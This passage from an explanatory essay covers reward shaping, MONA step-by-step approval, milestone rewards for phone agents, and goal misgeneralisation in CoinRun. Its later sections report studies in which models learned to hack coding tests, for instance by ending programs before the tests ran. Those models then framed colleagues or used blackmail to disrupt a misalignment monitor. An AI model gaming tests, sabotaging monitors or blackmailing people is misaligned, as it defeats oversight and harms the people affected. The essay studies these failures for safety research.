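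The size of a step therefore matters. If an agent submits a whole program at once, a 2,900-line table of memorised answers is a single step, and only an overseer who examines the code can reject it. If every command counts as a step, an overseer can disapprove of a search for the published fix, and passing the tests later won't offset that disapproval. Shorter steps are easier to judge but require more judgements and leave more of the planning to the overseer.

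Farquhar and colleagues argue that gaming within one step is usually easier to detect and less dangerous than a plan spread over many. This practical judgement seems reasonable for small steps, but it is not proven. Every step of a harmful plan might look good by coincidence, and MONA would then reinforce all of them. When the steps are written reasoning, rewarding how the reasoning looks may also make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

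### The cost of relying on foresight

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate a drawback of step-by-step approval with move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer relying on human judgement would probably have disapproved of it.

Suppose the overseer estimates that a strange move has a 30% chance of winning and a conventional one 50%, but the strange move would actually win 70% of the time. Ordinary training can discover this from the results of games. An agent trained with MONA keeps favouring the conventional move however long training lasts, because the results never enter its reward. Approval can therefore hold an agent to familiar methods even when better ones exist, whereas a misleading shaping potential does no permanent harm.

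Whether this is a good trade depends on the outcome check. A surprising strategy that wins at Go is a good one because the rules define winning exactly, but a surprising strategy that passes a programming project's weak tests may be a discovery or a hack. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect reward hacking and correct it.

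Real overseers will also be less accurate than the one in Camera Dropbox. Heath replaced that overseer's forecasts with simple classifiers trained on recorded episodes to predict intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have had too little training. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole also has little opportunity to cheat with two. The classifiers also learned from examples labelled as hacking, which a designer who can't recognise hacking wouldn't have.

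### Milestones in long agent tasks

Judging every step takes a lot of work when an agent operates a phone or a website over dozens of actions. One compromise is to reward milestones that a program can check, such as opening the right app or saving a file. These checks are harder for the agent to sway than an overseer's opinion, and they give it feedback before the end of the task.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, using agents that operate Android phones. When an attempt succeeds, a language model extracts a list of milestones from it, such as clicking the search button. If the agent later finds a better route, the language model updates the list. The agent has to reach the milestones in order and can't get credit for the same one twice.

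In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step earns the fraction of milestones reached, and the steps that reached them also earn a bonus. For example, if an attempt reaches three of four milestones before failing, each step earns 0.75 times a weight, before any bonus. The weight shrinks during training, so the outcome reward matters more over time.

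The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, which they did not use in training. These are the success rates:

| Reward | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome | 26.7% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
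| Process | 27.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Milestones and outcome | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Milestone rewards did best in all four comparisons, beating the next-best reward by 2.0 to 4.3 points. On the hardest phone tasks, the success rate was 19.0% with milestone rewards, 14.3% without training and 9.5% with outcome rewards. Those percentages are consistent with 4, 3 and 2 successes out of 21, so they are weak evidence of an advantage on long tasks in particular.

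However, the milestones in this experiment are less objective than they sound. The program counts a milestone as reached if its text is similar enough to a description of the agent's action. It doesn't check whether the action had the intended effect on the phone. An agent could in principle earn the reward by describing a click that did nothing, although Zheng and colleagues' success rates suggest that this wasn't a major problem. Checking the phone's actual state, for instance whether the file exists, would prevent this but would require a separate check for each kind of milestone.

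Even exact milestones would not repair a faulty outcome check. The outcome reward still counts, so any incentive to game the check remains. The method also copies its milestones from attempts that passed the outcome check. If an agent passed by tampering with the check, the tampering could become a milestone for later attempts.

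## What a learner trained on shaped rewards comes to pursue

In the corridor, an agent that has learned to go right earns the same return as one that has learned to reach the goal, however finely the reward scores each step. We therefore can't use guarantees about training returns, such as the one for potential-based shaping, to predict what either agent would do if someone moved the goal. But a reward can influence which rule an agent learns, and so whether it still pursues the designer's objective in new situations.

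### When the objective makes a poor reward

Designers sometimes have good reason to reward something other than the objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of reward as an optimisation problem of its own, often called the optimal reward problem. A fitness function $F$ scores the agent's whole lifetime $h$ and plays the part of the objective. The best reward for a learner $A$ is the one that leads it to the highest average fitness over the environments $E$ it might face:

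$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

The designer could always choose to reward fitness itself, so $r^*$ never does worse than that reward. It can do much better if the learner has too little time, memory or information to find the policy with the highest fitness.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is only ever one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see a worm only from the same square. It plans with a model that uses only its current observation, so it can't take into account which corridors it has just checked.

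Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with one for novelty, equal to $1-1/c$ for an action that the bird last took in the same state $c$ steps ago. These are averages over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, its model predicted food where it had eaten before, and the bird got stuck. The best combination of rewards gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating, which made the bird search the corridors systematically.

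Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping couldn't have done this. It leaves the best policy unchanged, and its influence fades as the agent learns, but this bird needs a reason to explore for its whole life. The bird does terribly when it is rewarded for exactly the objective, but does well when most of its reward is for something else.

However, they found such rewards by testing many candidates and measuring each one's fitness. In another experiment, they tried 54,000 reward functions for an agent that has to open boxes to get food. The best one encouraged opening boxes, but some others led the agent to keep the boxes open even longer without stopping to eat. They still consider it good advice not to use rewards to convey hunches about how to do a task.

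Singh, Lewis and colleagues see evolution as having solved a similar problem. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but it gave animals drives to eat, play and explore rather than a drive to have as many descendants as possible. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is useful. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom they quote, argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do better to aim only for descendants, but that without that understanding, it helps to value intermediate things such as food.

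Animals' drives can outlast the conditions that made them useful, as a taste for rich food does where food is plentiful. The comparison with AI training is loose, because animals keep receiving their inner rewards throughout life, while designers often stop training a model before they deploy it. What the model then pursues depends on what it learned from the rewards.

### An agent that kept its skill and missed the coin

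Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

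In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. An agent that gets stuck has instead failed to generalise its capabilities. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred with a sparse, correctly specified reward, so neither property guarantees that an agent learns the intended goal.

It is also hard to say exactly what this agent was pursuing, because the part that chose its actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right. But its estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them.

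Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. More variety was needed in mazes, where agents that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner still relied on its location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

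A little variety in the training levels may not prevent goal misgeneralisation, because it barely affects the average return. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore studies methods that look for training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that runs past a coin halfway along a level loses a reward of 10, but it loses nothing by running right in an ordinary level, so such a method would concentrate on levels where the coin has moved. In the paper's experiments, this approach showed promise for preventing goal misgeneralisation.

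### Bonuses as targets, and bonuses as evidence

An intermediate step can become a target even without a bonus. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to collect the key icons that showed how many keys it was carrying.

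One explanation they offer is that keys give more frequent feedback than chests, so the agent learns to pursue them more easily. If so, an explicit bonus for each key would probably strengthen the habit. Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. The agent needs all 5 keys to open as many chests as it can, so collecting every key serves both the bonus and the objective. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, the last 5 keys earn the bonus but open nothing, a conflict that a designer who looked only at training would miss.

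Potential-based shaping would remove the lasting incentive to collect spare keys, but the agent might still learn to seek them, as this one did with no bonus at all. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses the related case in which the reward function itself rewards a means to the goal. In its main example, the agent loops at that intermediate step forever. The fault there is in the reward, whereas the reward in the game with keys and chests was correct.

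Finer feedback can also help a learner distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but only if the two differ somewhere in training. If the coin is always at the far right, a bonus for approaching it and a bonus for moving right can be equal at every step, so making the reward denser adds no information about which goal the designer intended. If the coin is sometimes halfway along, a bonus based on the distance to it turns negative as soon as the agent runs past. With a sparse reward, the agent only misses the reward, which gives it much less information about what it did wrong.

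Reasoning steps offer more opportunities of this kind, since step labels can distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the right answer by luck. Training on such labels could therefore favour sound reasoning over getting the answer by any means, though that leaves open whether the preference would carry over to unfamiliar problems.

Researchers have compared dense and sparse rewards in changed environments, but they measured how well the agents performed rather than what they pursued. *SA-VLA* (2026) found that dense rewards made a robot-control model learn faster and more steadily. An advantage also appeared in new spatial arrangements without further training. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) tested agents in a 3D game with unfamiliar wall textures and in a Minecraft maze with a new goal location. Agents that switched from sparse to dense rewards during training did better than those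 trained on either kind throughout, and switching worked best within the first third of training.

These results show that reward density can affect how well behaviour carries over. They don't show what an agent learned to pursue, because an agent that fails after the goal moves may be lost or may be heading straight for the goal's old location. A direct test would train two agents in CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, give only one a distance bonus, then move the coin and record where each agent goes. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The claims that bonuses tend to become lasting targets and that denser feedback can prevent wrong targets are inferred from how learning works and from experiments with sparse rewards.

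### Reward as a reinforcer

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but that a trained system needn't come to pursue reward itself. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the habits that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training hasn't taught it to seek button presses.

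Training does select for systems that collect a lot of reward, as critics often reply, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that went along with the reward. If the goal was the only red object in training, then training selected just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution, similarly, selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Theorems about optimal policies don't settle whether a trained system will pursue reward, because they assume far more exploration than real agents carry out. For example, a person can decide never to try addictive drugs, while an algorithm that had to try everything would eventually try them.

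On this view, shaping is a schedule of reinforcement, and the designer should ask which behavior each bonus strengthens and in which situations. A bonus for picking up a key encourages the learner to seek keys, even if a later penalty cancels the bonus in the total reward. Turner also notes that people usually read rewards as statements of what the designer ultimately wants, and that reward shaping is the clearest exception.

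CoinRun fits the argument well, since the agent learned to run right and kept doing so when this no longer earned reward. But even if the argument is right, a bad reward can still train bad behaviour. An agent steering a boat can learn to circle through the same targets indefinitely without any concept of a score. Turner also limited the essay to a particular family of learning algorithms and had not yet analysed language models trained by reinforcement learning. Those models are trained on text about tests, scores and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce reasoning about how to score well, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

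### When learning to hack spreads

Reward hacking in training may also affect behaviour that the reward did not score. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious actors. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for wider misbehaviour that results from narrow training.

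Anthropic's model weights and training details are not public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained the models on programming problems with known loopholes. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the loopholes.

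In one test of wider behaviour, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a violation by a human colleague so that the firm expands AI trading. In another, it can use blackmail to stop a system that would detect misaligned models. The table gives misbehaviour rates for three of the worst runs with hints in the prompt, and for all four runs that learned to hack after training on documents:

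| Model and source of the hints | Average of six tests | Frames a colleague | Disrupts the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, documents (two runs) | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents (two runs) | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% |

The models learned to hack far more reliably than they became misaligned in other ways. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, learned to hack when given hints in the prompt, but its other misbehaviour increased little. Hacking may also not be the only cause of some of the highest rates of misalignment, because the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when Golechha and colleagues trained it with the loopholes closed.

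Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They trained it five times in each condition. By the end, the runs that had learned to hack did so nearly every time, and their scores on a broad set of misalignment tests had risen, unlike those of runs that never learned to hack.

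In a second condition, the training prompt stated that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack. The reward was the same in both conditions, so the difference in misalignment came from how the prompt described hacking. This is strong evidence that a reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, at least for this model and task. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

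Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same attitude beforehand, with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents or the reassuring prompt. A model's stated attitude to a reward therefore seems to be a poor guide to how training on that reward will change it.

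Cheating in a new setting doesn't always reflect a learned aim. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to write code just to pass it. Working alone, 7% did so anyway. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated. The agents had no further training, so the added sentence was enough to change their behavior.

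The training experiments all rewarded models for passing tests, so they don't show whether finer rewards make misbehaviour more or less likely to spread. Step-by-step approval might reduce the risk by discouraging cheating before it becomes a habit. A model that exploits a rubric by adding needless advice may also not associate this with cheating, and the damage could then stay confined to its answers. Both are guesses, and testing them would require training the same model on dense and sparse rewards that it can exploit equally well.
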